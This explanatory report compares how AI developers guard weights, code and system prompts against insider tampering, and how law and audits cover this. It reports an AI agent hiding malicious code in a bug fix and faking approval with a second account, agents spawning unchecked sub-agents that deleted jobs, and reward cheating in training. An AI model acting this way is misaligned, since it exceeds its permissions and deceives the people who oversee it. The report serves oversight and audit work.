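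OpenAI wrote its main 2026 document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. The framework lists multi-party approval, multi-factor login and detailed logging as examples of access controls on unreleased model weights. To guard against insiders, OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. The framework doesn't mention approval of code or prompt changes. Since multi-party approval is only an example, it's unclear whether every kind of access to the weights requires it.

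xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, names insiders among the threats that the company's security should address. For weights, xAI lists encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer". Role-based access limits who can reach the weights, but it doesn't require a second person to agree. xAI also lists system prompts among its safeguards, because they instruct the model to follow its refusal policy. It doesn't mention who may change them or who must approve a change. That is a surprising omission for a company that has twice blamed unauthorised prompt edits for Grok's answers. xAI promised extra checks on such edits in May 2025, and a reader of the framework can't tell whether they exist.

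In the previous version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI claimed only enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. In the new version, xAI promises a documented "Security Goal" that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, but it hasn't promised to publish the goal. The term "Security Goal" comes from the EU code, so the code probably prompted the change.

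Anthropic has published the most, spread over several documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't add much to the risk of a catastrophe. The policy lists unauthorised modification of models as one of the dangers, and the controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

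In the policy's change log, Anthropic also explains why its current security standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk, because dangerous use by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. That argument is reasonable for theft but doesn't apply to tampering, because one employee's edit can reach every user.

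*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, lists ten controls for protecting model weights, including two-party approval for access, hardware keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so the public can't tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

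Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge, and that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems holding weights. It also describes stricter control over changes to training. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs used in training, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and readmitted them only after repairs. Anthropic did this to stop models from learning to cheat, but requiring environments to be re-certified would also give reviewers a chance to spot sabotage by an employee. The company admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

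Google DeepMind and Meta have also published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes both in its comparison of twelve companies. It defines weight security, an element the policies share, as preventing access by unauthorised actors, but an employee who tampers with weights may be authorised to access them.

In the table, "silent" means the document doesn't mention the control, though the company may still have it. A dash means no finding either way.

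| Developer and date | Access to weights | Code changes | Prompt changes | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to August 2026 | Two-party approval; possible exceptions redacted | Signed commits and extra review in critical repositories; automated review of infrastructure code | Silent in the July 2026 policy | Central records planned for January 2027; gaps acknowledged |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Multi-party approval, given as an example | Silent | Silent | Detailed logging of access to weights |
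| xAI, June 2026 | Role-based access; silent on a second person | Silent | Silent; checks promised in May 2025 | Monitoring of transfers; silent on records of changes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, and Google, May 2024 | Security levels aimed at theft | Second engineer reviews most production code, with an exception for machine-learning development | Not named, but Google reviews deployment settings like code | Daily checks of running jobs |
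| Meta, February 2025 | A small group of experts, for the riskiest models | – | – | – |

### How much a monitoring claim covers

All three of the 2026 frameworks and policies mention monitoring, but the amount of checking this involves can vary widely. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, one of its monitors checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The risk report cited several cyber incidents as reasons for raising one of its risk ratings, and all of them happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

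Anthropic did not monitor some internal AI use at all. One employee whose use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, although monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

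In a second failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the biological-weapons filters for outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. A later review of stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Nothing suggests that anyone did this maliciously, but a malicious insider would want such a setting because it removes both a control and the evidence. A company can prevent this by recording every change to a filter's settings in a log that those settings can't turn off.

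### California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law doesn't prescribe specific controls, so a developer can comply by describing role-based access without mentioning whether a second person must approve changes.

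California law gives developers' published safety promises some force. Anthropic argues in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that developers can no longer quietly abandon safety practices they used to follow voluntarily. This constraint covers only practices they have written down.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower than its duty to describe security. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee planted a backdoor and the company removed it before anyone was hurt, this part of the definition would not apply. It's also uncertain whether poisoning the training data would count, because an authorised training job would have changed the weights.

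That part of the definition does not cover prompts. A harmful prompt edit could qualify under another part, which covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes such as help with a biological weapon. The May 2025 edit that made Grok bring up South Africa would have fallen far below that threshold.

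A developer's own framework might cover prompts indirectly. xAI's published framework lists system prompts as a safeguard, so an employee who deleted the refusal instructions could put the company in breach of it, though adding a political slant would not obviously do so.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, would widen the reporting duty by requiring developers to report any unauthorised, deliberate and malicious modification of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it injured anyone. This would clearly improve the reporting of discovered backdoors. The word "malicious" could cause problems, though, because a company may know that an employee changed the weights long before it knows why. The proposal also omits prompts, so a company would not have to report a deliberate prompt attack unless it led to a catastrophe.

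New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed insider modification more directly than California's SB 53. Its reportable incidents included a critical failure of the controls that limit who can modify a frontier model, if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. A company might have had to report that one person could replace a checkpoint, even if nobody had done it. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53, so the 2025 wording is no longer a reliable guide to what developers must report. Neither version sets an approval rule for system prompts.

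The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its security commitment covers risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Signatories must set a Security Goal that takes insiders into account. An appendix lists measures under headings that OpenAI's framework repeats almost word for word: protection of unreleased model parameters, hardening of access to them, insider threats and security assurance. This overlap explains why OpenAI's public account is organised around weights. The code's measures on screening staff and restricting access would also hinder an employee who wanted to alter a model, but they don't require a second person to approve a change to its prompt.

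### Voluntary standards and audit reports

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework comes closer to covering the whole service. Its practices include protecting code from tampering, reviewing it, and giving users a way to verify releases. A companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, extends the protection against unauthorised modification to training data, model weights and configuration parameters. A system prompt can reasonably count as configuration, but a company could read the term more narrowly. The framework has no certificate that a customer could ask to see.

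Governments can enforce such a standard through their contracts. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that, after a 2021 executive order, software companies had invested heavily in meeting NIST's framework to keep US federal contracts. It proposed that government contracts for AI likewise require compliance with NIST's framework and SLSA. An agency that buys a chatbot could also require two people to approve every prompt change, without a new law.

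RAND's security levels run from 1 to 5. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND designed the levels to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic's July 2026 policy extends them to modification, recommending security roughly in line with level 4 against attackers who might steal or modify weights. A developer could reach a high level by guarding against copying and still let one engineer edit the prompt.

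xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, a standard for companies that hold sensitive government information. It requires a company to review and approve changes to its systems, but the company defines which types of change the rule covers. It could include server settings and leave out prompts.

OpenAI and xAI also cite SOC 2 Type II reports. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant checks a company's controls against general criteria, including one on authorising, testing and approving changes to software, data and infrastructure. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company describes the system under examination and lists its own controls, which the accountant then tests.

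If the listed controls include "a colleague approves every change before it merges", a Type II report is real evidence that the company usually followed that rule, and it can also list the exceptions the accountant found. Knowing only that a report exists tells a reader much less. The controls might require only that "management authorises changes", which one person could satisfy. The examination might also have covered the service for business customers but not the settings database that holds the prompt.

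Sampling limits the evidence too. If 1% of all changes skipped approval and the accountant tests 25 changes, the chance of finding at least one that skipped it is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Companies normally share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential. For anyone who can get a copy, it helps to read the system's boundaries, the wording of the approval control and the exceptions before the accountant's overall opinion.

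### How an outsider could check a claim

To check a developer's claim that nobody can change its chatbot's prompt alone, an auditor can start with configuration exports, which are copies of the rules the developer's systems enforce. For a prompt repository, these include the branch rules, the list of accounts that can bypass them, and the file that names the prompt's owners. The auditor should make the export with a read-only account or watch someone make it, because the company could edit a file before sending it. A single export shows the rules on one day, so the auditor also needs the log of changes to them.

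The exports cover only the systems the company has mentioned. To find others, the auditor can start from the prompt on a live server and trace it back through the package and the commit to the two people who approved it. Starting from the list of approved changes would miss unapproved edits, which aren't on it. If the live text has no matching commit, the company has a route to production that it didn't mention.

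An auditor can trace a sample of past changes the same way, but a sample can miss a rare improper change. For prompts, the auditor can check every change, because a prompt edited four times a week changes only about 200 times a year.

Each approval has to be traceable to a person, not just to an account. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent sent a real open-source project a change with malicious code hidden inside a genuine bug fix. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, it then used a second account under its control to make the change look approved. An auditor who only counted accounts would have passed the change. Inside a company, personnel records and the log of login resets can help expose such accounts.

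An auditor can test the controls by supervising attempts to make an unapproved change. The company and the auditor first agree on a harmless sentence to add to the prompt and a copy of the service that only the auditor's test accounts use. An ordinary engineer and one administrator from each role then each try to add the sentence without a colleague's approval. The auditor records whether the system refused, who received an alert and how quickly, and whether the log survived. The administrators' attempts matter most, because administrators can change the rules. A board member or the head of security should know about the exercise beforehand, so that nobody can later pass off a real attack as a test.

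A refusal shows only that one route was closed to one role on that day, so the auditor should repeat the test at short notice, and again after any major change to the systems.

In February and March 2026, a staff member at METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise tested monitoring, so it isn't evidence about approvals. Anthropic also plans a third-party review of its scaling policy about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not the results. It could confirm that a report appeared on time without examining who can edit a prompt.

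### Confidential reports or publication

Developers have good reasons to keep some details from the public. A thief could use a list of the administrators' exceptions to decide whom to bribe, and a malicious employee could use it to decide which route to try. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of the training data of future AI models. A regulator could read such details without making them public. Companies may also report incidents more candidly if the reports stay private. Anthropic's proposals would exempt these reports from public-records laws, as Anthropic says existing state law does.

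Confidential disclosure works only if the regulator has the skill and the will to act. Users would have to trust an agency as well as the company, and the agency might be reluctant to embarrass a firm that supplies its own government. Publication lets more people find mistakes. Outsiders discovered the February 2025 line in Grok's prompt because they could read the prompt. Anthropic's published change log also lets them see that the company narrowed its standard on insiders, and OpenAI has promised a change log for material updates to its framework. Employees are an important audience because they can recognise false public claims. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the guaranteed readership of its fully unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, which makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people able to object.

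The two approaches can be combined. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied non-public evidence, and METR published its review and identified which evidence was public. Readers couldn't check the private evidence, but they could read the judgement of an outsider who had seen it. Such reviews still depend on somebody asking for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

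Anthropic's proposals would have developers describe their security publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency the details on request. This division is sensible, but the public requirement is too vague. OpenAI and xAI both already use the general description "Access is tightly managed", and customers can't tell from it whether one employee can rewrite the prompt.

A better rule would require every developer to publish a few facts about its controls. These could include, separately for weights, code, prompts and live settings, whether a change needs a second person, whether administrators can bypass that requirement, how often anyone used emergency access in the past year, and when an outsider last tested the controls. Developers would disclose role names, exceptions and alarm thresholds only to the regulator.

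Publishing the minimum number of people needed to secretly alter a model or its prompts is harder to justify while that number is still one, because attackers would learn that they need only bribe one person or steal one account. The company could give the regulator the number immediately and publish it after a fixed period, perhaps six months. That would give the company time to fix the weakness, and it would have to disclose if it had made no fixes.
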